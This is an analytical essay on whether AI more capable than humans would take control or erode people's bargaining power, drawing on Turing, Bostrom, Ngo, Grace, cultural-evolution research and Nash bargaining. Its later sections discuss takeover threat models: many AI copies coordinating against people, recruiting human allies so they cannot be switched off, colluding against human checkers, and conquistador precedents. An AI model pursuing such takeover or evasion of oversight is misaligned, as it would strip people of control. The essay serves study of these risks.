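# Would people lose bargaining power and control if machines became more intelligent than they are?

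## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

People control the planet as no other animal does. They have settled every continent and domesticated hundreds of species, and over the past 70,000 years their number has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand to more than eight billion. Most accounts credit this to general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) reports this as the standard view, though the paper itself challenges the value of that ability. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all the valuable work that people can do, would also have general intelligence, quite possibly more than people have.

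Writers who worry about this make two different claims. One is that machines more capable than people might overpower people or ignore them. The other is that people might lose their leverage over employers, governments and armies that no longer needed them, even if machines always obeyed orders. Evidence for one claim is mostly not evidence for the other.

### The second species argument

The claim about overpowering usually rests on a comparison with animals. AI Impacts, a research group, keeps a wiki of arguments that AI poses an existential risk, roughly a risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent loss. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, has three steps:

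1. Humans dominate other animals, to the point of sending some of them extinct, primarily because of superior cognitive abilities. When people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it, and the reason is that people are more cognitively capable.
2. So if another "species" with better cognitive abilities appears, it will take over from people the power to decide what happens, and most of what could have made the future worth having will be lost.
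3. AI will become that species.

Few people would dispute that humans usually get the land when they compete with other animals for it, but intelligence may not be the reason. AI Impacts lists two objections to that explanation. Elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not rule them, and human success may owe more to knowledge stored in culture and artefacts than to individual brains.

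The second step makes an even bolder inference, from what explained one species' rise to what would decide any later contest. It also concludes that a future outside human control is worth little, which is a separate claim because humans could in principle lose control to something that treated them well. The shorter version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* leaves out the loss of value and concludes only that AI will dominate humans. It also attributes human dominance to "coordination abilities" as well as cognitive ones. If people won by cooperating in large numbers, one very clever machine may not be enough. The same page includes the objection that powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence.

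The comparison predates computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*, sent a letter titled "Darwin Among the Machines" to The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. He asked what creature would succeed man as ruler of the earth, and answered that people were already building it. He thought man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better for it. He then called for every machine to be destroyed. It is hard to tell how much of this he meant.

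In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said he expected thinking machines to surpass human abilities soon. Citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) quotes this line in *If We Succeed* and reads it as a natural response to the question of how people could forever keep power over things more powerful than themselves.

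The statistician I. J. Good (1966, often cited as 1965) argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any person at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people often leave out when they quote the sentence.

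The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a machine more intelligent than they are. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell called this the gorilla problem, the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside much more intelligent machines. In Campanella's (2024) account, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance about ten million years ago. People, by contrast, would be building their successors on purpose, so they have a say that the gorillas' ancestors did not.

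The fullest version of the argument comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He argues that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with human ones, and that they will gain control of humanity's future. Two of those four premises concern goals. The three steps on the wiki don't mention goals, but they should, because a very intelligent machine with nothing to pursue would not compete with anyone for land. Ngo argues that human success, too, took a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as intelligence. He is most confident that people will build the superior AIs and least confident that these will be agents with large-scale goals. Russell thinks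 a catastrophe requires less, only a highly competent machine with a fixed objective, given to it by people who could not specify exactly what they wanted.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the shortest version of the argument in the first essay of a 2024 series. He says AGIs would be like a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans, and that this is scary. He calls the argument "very far from airtight logic" but likes it as an aid to intuition. That seems about right. The comparison with humans' power over other animals is a reason to investigate, but it can't settle anything until someone shows what human dominance came from.

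### The argument from inferiority

People can also lose control without anybody taking it from them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) gives the example of cars, where human control may soon become a disadvantage and then a rarity. The same may happen everywhere people use their judgement. In the argument, AI systems become much more competent at making decisions, so people hand over most decisions where competence matters. The systems may also gain decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are competent enough to manipulate the situation. Humans then no longer control the future, and it goes badly by human values. AI that was only cheaper or faster than people, without having better judgement, could have the same effect.

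Apart from the manipulation, nothing in this argument involves machines disobeying people. AI Impacts quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who wrote in 2014 that direct human control gets harder once machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. It also quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who in 2023 imagined an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. Although the child owns the company, interviews and references will not help him tell an honest manager from one who only appears reasonable.

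The main objection is that software far superior to people already exists and does not seem to disempower its users. *Ten arguments* adds that companies are more competent than any individual but do not overpower their customers, because customers keep track of which ones deserve trust and make them compete. Both replies are good as long as people can judge results. A driver using a route planner chooses the destination, notices if the car arrives somewhere else, and can turn round. Cotra's heir can do none of this, even though he could legally dismiss his manager. The argument therefore depends on whether people could still check and undo what the machines decide, which they might be able to do even if they were worse at deciding.

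Russell adds a slower danger. Machines that served people faithfully might still leave them "progressively enfeebled", as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909). Russell's reason is that exertion is tiring, so people would be tempted to design machines that help them a little more than is good for them.

### The dependence argument

The argument about bargaining power is that employers, governments and armies serve ordinary people partly because they need them. Firms need workers, who can quit. Governments need incomes to tax, and armies need soldiers, who can refuse to fight. If machines did the work and the fighting, and governments could fund themselves by taxing machines and their owners, people would have less to withhold. They could then expect to get less from these institutions, unless something other than being needed protected them.

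This argument can hold even if every AI obeys its owner. Obedience makes one part of the problem worse, because a machine that always obeys won't strike or desert, as workers and soldiers can. Making AI perfectly controllable would answer the second species argument, but not this one.

Butler's letter already contains the core of the argument. He expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, and he expected that protection to lapse once machines could reproduce by themselves. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, likewise foresaw that once machines took over the problems of science and technology "it will no longer be necessary for people to work". He went straight on to whether the outcome would be utopia or extermination, and to the importance of giving the machines the aim of serving human beings. That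 aim leaves open which human beings they would serve. Russell notes that corporations, elites or countries may try to hoard general-purpose AI and its benefits. The closest of AI Impacts' ten entries is "human non-alignment", the concern that AI may empower some people to bring about futures that most others would consider catastrophic.

For a long time this claim got much less scrutiny than the one about takeover. In 2020, Ngo mentioned the centralisation of economic power as a possible harm, but declined to put much credence in such arguments until someone had explored them thoroughly. Later writers have used the term "gradual disempowerment" for a loss of human influence across the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover.

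The argument's weak point is the claim that people's power depends "partly" on their usefulness, because it doesn't say how much. Rich countries support millions of pensioners who neither work nor serve in the army. Pensioners vote, own property and have working children, so their position may still depend on other people's usefulness. But the example could also show how well votes and property protect people who are not useful. Choosing between these readings requires historical evidence.

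### Intelligence, power, control and bargaining position

Some definitions of intelligence make the second species argument look stronger than it is. The AI researcher Shane Legg defined intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and he defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Together, these make the step from intelligence to power nearly true by definition. A commenter on Ngo's report objected to this and asked for a definition that left open the empirical question of whether being smarter leads to better outcomes. Defining general intelligence as the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task does leave it open, because a person can be brilliant in that sense and still be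 unable to get out of prison.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but that this does them little good. The reply answers Kelly's objection, because a species can dominate without leading on every dimension. But it doesn't establish which dimensions matter, and the argument has to specify them.

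Control is the ability to decide what happens and to reverse it. Someone can be treated well without having control, as Butler's horses and dogs are. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal, and its bargaining position is how much it can obtain in a deal, given both sides' outside options.

People can lose one of these without losing the others. A surgeon whom every hospital wants can demand a high fee without having any say in how the hospital is run. A retired shareholder has no labour to withhold but can still vote out a board of directors who are all cleverer than he is. AI Impacts illustrates its page with the coronation of Henry VI of England, a child king who held official power but lacked the competence to use it in his own interests.

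### A worked bargain

The standard way to quantify a bargaining position is the solution that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. Suppose a worker and a firm can produce 100 together and must agree on how to divide it. If they don't agree, the worker can get 10 elsewhere and the firm gets 0.

Nash's rule picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. If the worker gets w, the worker gains w − 10 and the firm gains 100 − w. The product (w − 10)(100 − w) is largest at w = 55, where each side gains 45. When the two sides divide a fixed sum of money, as here, the rule gives each side its outside option plus half of what remains.

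Now the firm buys a machine that would earn it 90 with no worker. The outside options add up to 100, so nothing remains to split, and the worker gets 10 despite being as skilled and productive as before.

| Situation | Worker's outside option | Firm's outside option | Left to split | Worker gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 10 | 0 | 90 | 55 | 45 |
| Machine does part of the job | 10 | 40 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
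| Machine does nearly all of it | 10 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Other employers have the machine too, and the worker has nowhere else to go | 0 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 95 |

Under Nash's rule, the worker loses half a unit for every unit that the firm's outside option rises, so the decline is steady. Under another rule that game theorists use, an outside option matters only when it beats what the party would get anyway. The worker would then start at 50 and stay there until the machine alone could earn the firm more than 50, after which every further unit would come out of the worker's share. Wages could therefore stay level for years while machines improved, and then fall fast.

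This simplified example holds the total at 100, although machines might make the total much larger and goods much cheaper. It includes only one firm bidding for the worker. It also covers only wages, but a worker who owned part of the machine would have an outside option that rose along with the firm's.

### The premises

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) finds that people who argue about AI risk mostly disagree about what causes what and about what will happen. Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises, then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs about existential risk but only 37% of the 2,358 pairs about employment, so many optimistic and pessimistic views about jobs are compatible. Podcast guests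 are an unusual sample, and the paper does not judge who is right, but history and economics can test claims about causes.

For the second species argument to hold, these would have to be true:

1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, or because of something else that machines would also have.
2. Greater intelligence brings power over people as well as over animals, even though people can see trouble coming, cooperate, and own the buildings that the machines run in.
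3. Machines will surpass people in the abilities that matter here, and will pursue goals that conflict with human ones.

For the dependence argument to hold, these would:

4. Machines will do the work that employers, governments and armies need, so cheaply that people cannot go on earning a good living from whatever they still do relatively well.
5. Ordinary people gained political power in part because rulers needed their work, taxes and military service, and they fare worse where rulers do not.
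6. Votes, ownership and law will not protect people well enough once that need has gone.

And both arguments need one more:

7. People cannot secure their position in advance through a bargain with the machines, or with the machines' owners, that the stronger side will still keep when it no longer has to.

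## Do humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent?

The second species argument starts from the claim that people rule other animals because they think better. The obvious evidence is the human brain, which is about three times the size of a great ape's and uses a lot of energy, so it must have been worth having. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) describes the general intelligence hypothesis, which holds that a bigger brain helped with every kind of thinking, letting people remember more, learn faster, draw sounder inferences and plan further ahead.

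Some evolutionary psychologists defend a version of this idea under the name "cognitive niche". In their view, most animals have mental skills that evolved for particular tasks, such as the memory of birds that hide food, but people can work out how an unfamiliar plant or animal behaves and invent a way to exploit it within one lifetime. Deer can't evolve a defence against a new kind of trap nearly that fast. If people came to dominate other animals by improvising faster than those animals could adapt, a machine that improvised faster than people would have the same advantage over them.

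The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich think that explaining human dominance by intelligence gives individuals too much credit. The hunters of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) counts seven tools, four of them made only for making arrows, four kinds of wood and six other materials. Small errors ruin the arrow. Probably no single hunter worked all this out. Each hunter copied the method from someone good at it, perhaps improved a detail, and passed it on. Anthropologists call the result cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent.

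Cooperation is a large part of this explanation too. Experts have to let learners watch, and once people trade and share, nobody needs to master every craft. Much of what looks like innate intelligence in adults, such as the ability to do arithmetic, also comes from other people.

Both sides agree that a species needs a brain capable of learning culture to have it. They disagree about whether humans came to dominate other animals mainly through their ability to work things out or their ability to learn from others.

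### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. Some tasks were physical, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging quantities or using a stick to reach something. Others were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution, understanding a pointing gesture or following someone's gaze. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on both kinds of task.

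| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical problems and scored about twice as high on social ones. The apes had grown up in close contact with people, so a lack of exposure does not easily explain their lower social scores.

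The result is a little less clear-cut than it looks. The social score averages three groups of tasks, one of which consists of a single copying task with three trials. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to about 20. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that the children did better on physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause without handling a tool, such as working out which cup held the reward when only one rattled. The distinctively human ability might therefore be understanding unseen causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be closer to general intelligence than the paper's title suggests.

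The age difference is a bigger problem. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers because they had not yet started school, which makes sense if culture produces the later difference. But toddlers' brains also have years of growing to do, and the experiment can't separate the effects of culture from those of brain growth. It does show that human children are very good at learning from others before they are any better than chimpanzees at using sticks to fetch things.

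### Tools in Tasmania and Oceania

If people owe their tools to shared knowledge, a group that loses contact with others should lose some of its tools, however intelligent its members are. Henrich argues that this happened in Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years.

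Henrich's explanation is a model of imperfect copying. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they know. Most copies come out worse than the original, but a few come out better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. The average change in skill per generation is

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here z is the average skill, α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of people learning from one another. The 0.577 is a mathematical constant. A larger group is more likely to include someone who becomes more skilled than the teacher. Average skill grows only if N exceeds e^(α/β − 0.577), and it decays if N is smaller.

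Henrich estimates that N was about 800 in Tasmania, out of 4,000 inhabitants, because he excludes children, older people rarely take up new crafts, and men and women learned different ones. Suppose, for illustration, that N was 4,000 before the seas rose and that β is 1.

| Skill | Change per generation, N = 4,000 | Change per generation, N = 800 | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
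| Hard to copy (α = 8) | +0.87 | −0.74 | about 1,670 |
| Easy to copy (α = 5) | +3.87 | +2.26 | about 83 |

The smaller group loses the hard skill and keeps improving the easy one, but more slowly. This fits Henrich's reading of the archaeological record, in which Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better while bone tools disappeared. He also argues that Tasmania's cold coast did not make the lost tools useless. Tierra del Fuego is colder, and its people had bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and in touch with groups to the north.

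Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute the facts as well as the model. They accept only one artefact as definitely lost, the bone point, which people made by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on weaving baskets and building seaworthy bark canoes, which is harder. If isolation destroys the hardest skills first, the canoes should have gone before the bone points. (Henrich describes the same boats as crude rafts that women towed while swimming, so the two sides don't even agree about the boats.)

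Evidence from other places is mixed too. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) counted the kinds of fishing and shellfishing tools, and the working parts in each, in ten island groups around the time of early European contact. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a crab trap with a baited lever as 16. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern in 40 small farming and herding societies, where population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of parts.

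Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested whether population size explains the complexity of a society's tools, alongside at least one rival explanation such as the risk of running out of food. Two supported the population explanation and six did not. Larger societies also have more specialists, and neither supporting study controlled for specialisation. Specialists could make more complex tools because they practise more, even though fewer people learn each craft.

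Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defended the theory later in 2016 in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, arguing that several of the six negative studies counted the wrong thing. They said the theory concerns how many people share information, which a headcount of one tribe misses if the tribe trades ideas with its neighbours. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since nobody can measure exactly who shared information with whom centuries ago. Islands are a better test because the sea limits contact. Henrich and colleagues add that their case depends little on Tasmania alone, and that laboratory experiments support the model.

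Some experiments support the hypothesis that larger populations develop more complex culture, but one with paper planes found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), planes flew further over successive generations when people could study one earlier plane, but not when they could study two or four, possibly because they couldn't keep track of so many designs. In 2023, *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity* called the population hypothesis "prominent yet highly debated".

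So the claim that bigger populations make better tools is not strong enough to rely on heavily. The cultural account needs only the weaker claim that people learn skills and knowledge from earlier generations. Vaesen and colleagues dispute what makes a culture more or less complex, but they don't deny this weaker claim, and they stress how much Tasmanians passed on through song, dance and stories.

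### Timing

The oldest fossils that most researchers assign to our species are about 300,000 years old and come from people whose brains were about as large as ours. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so people with modern-sized brains lived by foraging for about 96% of their history. As recently as 70,000 years ago, they may have been hardly more numerous than chimpanzees are today, and there was little reason to think they had more power over the planet than any other species.

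This is hard to explain if individual intelligence is enough for dominance. Human minds may have changed late, in ways that skulls don't show, and some archaeologists have proposed a genetic change about 50,000 years ago. That could help to explain why people spread across the world when they did. It explains farming much less well, because farming arose separately in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, among populations that had been apart for thousands of years. Population growth since then was also far too fast for better genes to have driven it. The stock of knowledge did change, as did the number of people adding to it.

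The cultural account does not easily explain the delay either, because people had culture throughout. According to some genetic estimates that Vaesen and colleagues cite, Africa's population was shrinking when more complex tools and symbols appeared there, and Europe's was at a historic low when they appeared in Europe. The erratic climate of the last ice age may have delayed farming. Humans also came to dominate other animals in stages. Hunters probably helped to wipe out many of the large animals of Australia and the Americas long before anyone there farmed, though researchers still disagree about how much the climate contributed.

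A human brain was probably necessary for humans to dominate other animals, but far from sufficient. Knowledge took a very long time to start accumulating, and then accumulated very fast.

### Elephants and moths

Greater intelligence does not reliably bring dominance among animals. Elephants do not control moths, and chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans are all endangered even though they are among the most intelligent animals. AI Impacts adds that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term to explain much, because a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over anyone.

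One reply is that intelligence leads to dominance only above a threshold. An elephant's intelligence helps it find water, but most of what it works out dies with it. A species that can keep and improve what its members discover can change its way of life faster than other species can evolve. Henrich's formula has a threshold of this kind for population size. Just below it a skill slowly decays, and just above it the skill improves, without any change in anyone's brain.

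The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the second species argument. Only one living species is above the threshold, so comparisons between living animals can't show what happens when two species are both above it and one is more intelligent. Neanderthals are the closest known case. Their brains were as large as ours, they made sophisticated tools, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, but nobody knows whether that was because modern humans were more intelligent, because modern humans lived in larger and better-connected groups, or because Neanderthals were unlucky.

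If humans dominate other animals mainly because they can accumulate knowledge at all, more intelligent machines would gain less of an advantage over people than people gained over apes, since people already have that ability. But if greater intelligence keeps speeding up the accumulation of knowledge, the machines could still pull far ahead. We can't tell from the history of animals which of these is true.

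### What would follow for machines

The cultural account offers some reassurance about a single brilliant machine, which would be in the position of one brilliant human alone in a forest. But AI systems are unusually well suited to culture. A Fuegian boy had to learn all 14 steps of arrow-making, and his son had to learn them again. What an AI model learns in training is stored in a file of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it exactly in minutes and run as many copies as their computers allow. Ngo counted replication and cultural learning among the ways AGI could become superintelligent.

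Henrich's formula is a useful rough guide here, although he built it for human crafts. Exact copying makes α zero, so the machines would never lose a skill as Tasmanians may have done. But it also makes β zero, so under the formula a million identical copies would preserve what they know without improving it. To improve, the copies have to try different things, somebody or something has to identify the best results, and the other copies have to adopt them. Adopting them is harder than copying a file, because there is no simple way to add one system's training to another's. The copies can still exchange notes on what they have learned, as people do.

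Adding learners helps less than one might expect, because the upward push grows with the logarithm of their number. Going from a thousand learners to a million does not quite double it. The paper-plane experiment suggests that extra examples are also useless to a learner who can't sort through them. Machines can consider far more designs at once than a person can, but they still need a way to tell which is best. That is easy for a computer program that either passes its tests or fails, and hard for a decision whose results take 20 years to appear.

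Even with these limits, a group of machines that kept everything it learned, varied its methods and shared what worked would have the main advantage that the cultural account credits to humans, and would accumulate knowledge much faster. Anyone who accepts that account should probably worry more about large numbers of connected AI systems than about a single very intelligent one. This leaves open whether many copies could overpower people.

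One reason to worry less is that today's AI systems learned most of what they know from text, pictures and computer programs that people made. People still have that knowledge, and they can learn from what the machines add. Chimpanzees could never do this with human culture; they copied a simple demonstrated solution only one time in ten. A person who reads a machine's proof or uses a drug it developed is taking part in the same culture as the machine. The analogy with apes therefore fails in an important way, as long as people can follow what the machines have found. If machines exchanged results too quickly for anyone to read, or in a form that only they could use, people would be much more like the chimpanzees.

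The second is physical. Besides information, human culture includes mines, power stations and chip factories, and the skills of the people who keep them running, many of which nobody has written down. AI systems can't operate without all this, whereas early humans needed nothing from gorillas. Machines that shared excellent knowledge but couldn't repair an electrical transformer would still depend on people. Butler's proviso about machines that reproduce by themselves still applies, but better reasoning won't enable them to do that without robots able to do the physical work.

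## Does greater intelligence bring power over people?

Ngo, who wrote the fullest version of the second species argument, doesn't think greater intelligence would be enough by itself to gain power over people. People today know far more than stone-age people did, but he doubts that one modern person, sent back with only that knowledge, could take over the stone-age world. That person would have no steel or allies and would be vulnerable while asleep.

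AGI would lack some of these handicaps. Developers could copy it, so it would not be alone. It could think faster than people, its copies might coordinate better than people do, and together they might invent technologies that nobody else had. In Ngo's view, people's chances of keeping control depend on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly developers restrict them, and how well companies and governments cooperate. The last three are mostly about people, so whether greater intelligence brings power depends on what people do as well as on how intelligent the machines are.

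### Other sources of power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) think the focus should be on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They attribute people's power to knowledge and tools, much as the cultural account of human success does. AI is one of those tools, so they compare AI acting alone with people who use AI, and doubt that it will be meaningfully more capable. They make an exception for games such as chess, where a person working with a machine can hardly do better than accept its moves, but they think few real tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation.

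Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. For people to lose control, capable systems would also have to acquire power and then act against people's interests. Writers who worry about superintelligence mostly expect AI systems to gain power anyway, and try to give them good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI systems from gaining power, by auditing and monitoring them, giving each one only the access its task requires, and building in automatic cut-offs.

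People hand power to capable systems because doing so is profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if a person has to approve every action, that person usually ends up approving them without real scrutiny, or the business loses out to a less careful one. They still expect markets to favour well-controlled AI, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. This is plausible when the owner notices the mistakes and pays for them. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission in an argument about power. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls it deeply wrong to treat AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs.

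Katja Grace (2022) argues more directly against the link between intelligence and power in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. Money, social standing, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI system may have none of them. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly more intelligent than their voters, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, "isn't a major force in the world". AI systems can't vote, and they generally don't receive wages, so the money from even their most brilliant work goes to their owners.

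A superhuman machine might differ from people far more than people differ from one another. Grace answers that the range of human ability is already wide, since about 2,000 rating points separate the best chess players from the worst. But clever people also live under laws that stop them from robbing their neighbours, and most don't want to rule anyone. Mensa's members have no common aim, so their lack of power doesn't tell us much about what a large group of very clever agents could do if they shared one.

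Grace's point about scale is harder to answer. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century, worked on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann couldn't have done the work in an afternoon either. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that her objections either have already been answered or don't apply to a slightly different version of the argument. Her objection about scale is much weaker if there are a hundred million AIs rather than one.

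### Employing someone more competent

People often give power to those who know more than they do, and usually keep control. A patient can't follow a surgeon's reasoning, but she can ask a second surgeon, and she can sue if the operation goes wrong. Both options rely on other experts, who have no reason to cover up for the first surgeon.

Grace tests the standard argument that AI will end in catastrophe by replacing "AI" with "corporation". Corporations are powerful and pursue goals that differ from what is good for everyone, so by the same reasoning they should have destroyed the world, but they haven't. She allows that this may be because corporations consist of people, in which case the argument about AI has to include that difference.

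A company staffed by people differs from one staffed by AI in an important way. If it set out to do something monstrous, it would need many of its employees to go along with it, and some would refuse or call a journalist. A company staffed by AI would have far fewer people who could do either.

Second opinions might also stop working, because another copy of the same model doesn't give an independent one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, told Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds would "get to decide almost everything". People could use one developer's system to check another's, which would help as long as the two systems didn't share the same faults or cooperate against the people checking them.

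Distrust of AI gives people some protection for now. Grace points out that nobody knows how to verify what an AI system values, so employers have a reason to prefer a person, or a simpler program, wherever trustworthiness matters. That reason weakens as AI's advantage in competence grows, because at some point a rival who risks using it will win the business.

### How many copies could the training hardware run?

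Holden Karnofsky (2022) argues that machines would not need to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because there could be so many of them. His calculation, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, relies on the fact that training a model takes vastly more computing than running it. Whoever has the computers to train a model can therefore use them afterwards to run a great many copies. He imagines an AI built around 2036 that can do anything a person could do while working remotely, and takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, adjusting them for a fairly early arrival:

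1. Training the AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. Dividing one by the other gives 10^16 seconds of running time.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 320 million years.

So the same amount of computing could run about 300 million copies for a year each, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

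We can repeat this calculation for current models. By outside estimates, the largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 operations. A language model needs about two operations per token (a word or piece of a word) for each parameter (a number set by training) in use. Leading developers don't publish their models' parameter counts, so we assume 200 billion are in use, which gives 4 × 10^11 operations per token. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or roughly 3.3 tokens per second, so a copy producing text at that pace would need about 1.3 × 10^12 operations per second.

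| | Karnofsky's AI of about 2036 | A large model of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train it | 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Operations per second to run one copy | 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^12 |
| Copies that could run for a year | about 320 million | about 12 million |

Real hardware would run fewer copies, perhaps a quarter as many, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text than when they train a model. Twelve million copies at speaking pace would do as much work as one million at 12 times that pace. This is close to the bottom of the range in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. He expects the computers of about 2027 to be able to run millions of copies of the model they trained, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

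The claim about numbers holds up fairly well, even with figures much smaller than Karnofsky's. But a count of copies doesn't measure what each copy can do, and if a model can't finish a job, running 12 million copies of it won't change that. More importantly, Karnofsky openly assumes that the copies want to defeat people and will work together to do it, and he leaves the question of why they would want this to other essays. He answers the objection that many companies and governments would have their own AIs, which would balance one another, by saying that only the total matters if all the AIs coordinate against people. But they may not coordinate, since AIs with different goals would have as much reason to fight each other as countries do.

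The copies would also run on computers in buildings that people own, and people could switch those computers off. Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find ways around this, for instance by recruiting human allies to hold property for them. If he is right, the AIs would need help from people, at least at first.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo examined cases where a tiny force beat a vastly larger one. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with 168 men. Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa and Malacca for Portugal in 1510 and 1511 with one to two thousand men. Kokotajlo concluded that a small group with a modest lead in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer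 a large part of the world, even if it knows little about the place at first.

The Spaniards had a great deal of help from local allies and disease. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had been fighting for decades, and went back with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies. Smallpox had reached the city before he returned, killing the new emperor and a large part of the population. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war, which may have started because a European disease killed the previous emperor. Several peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined him.

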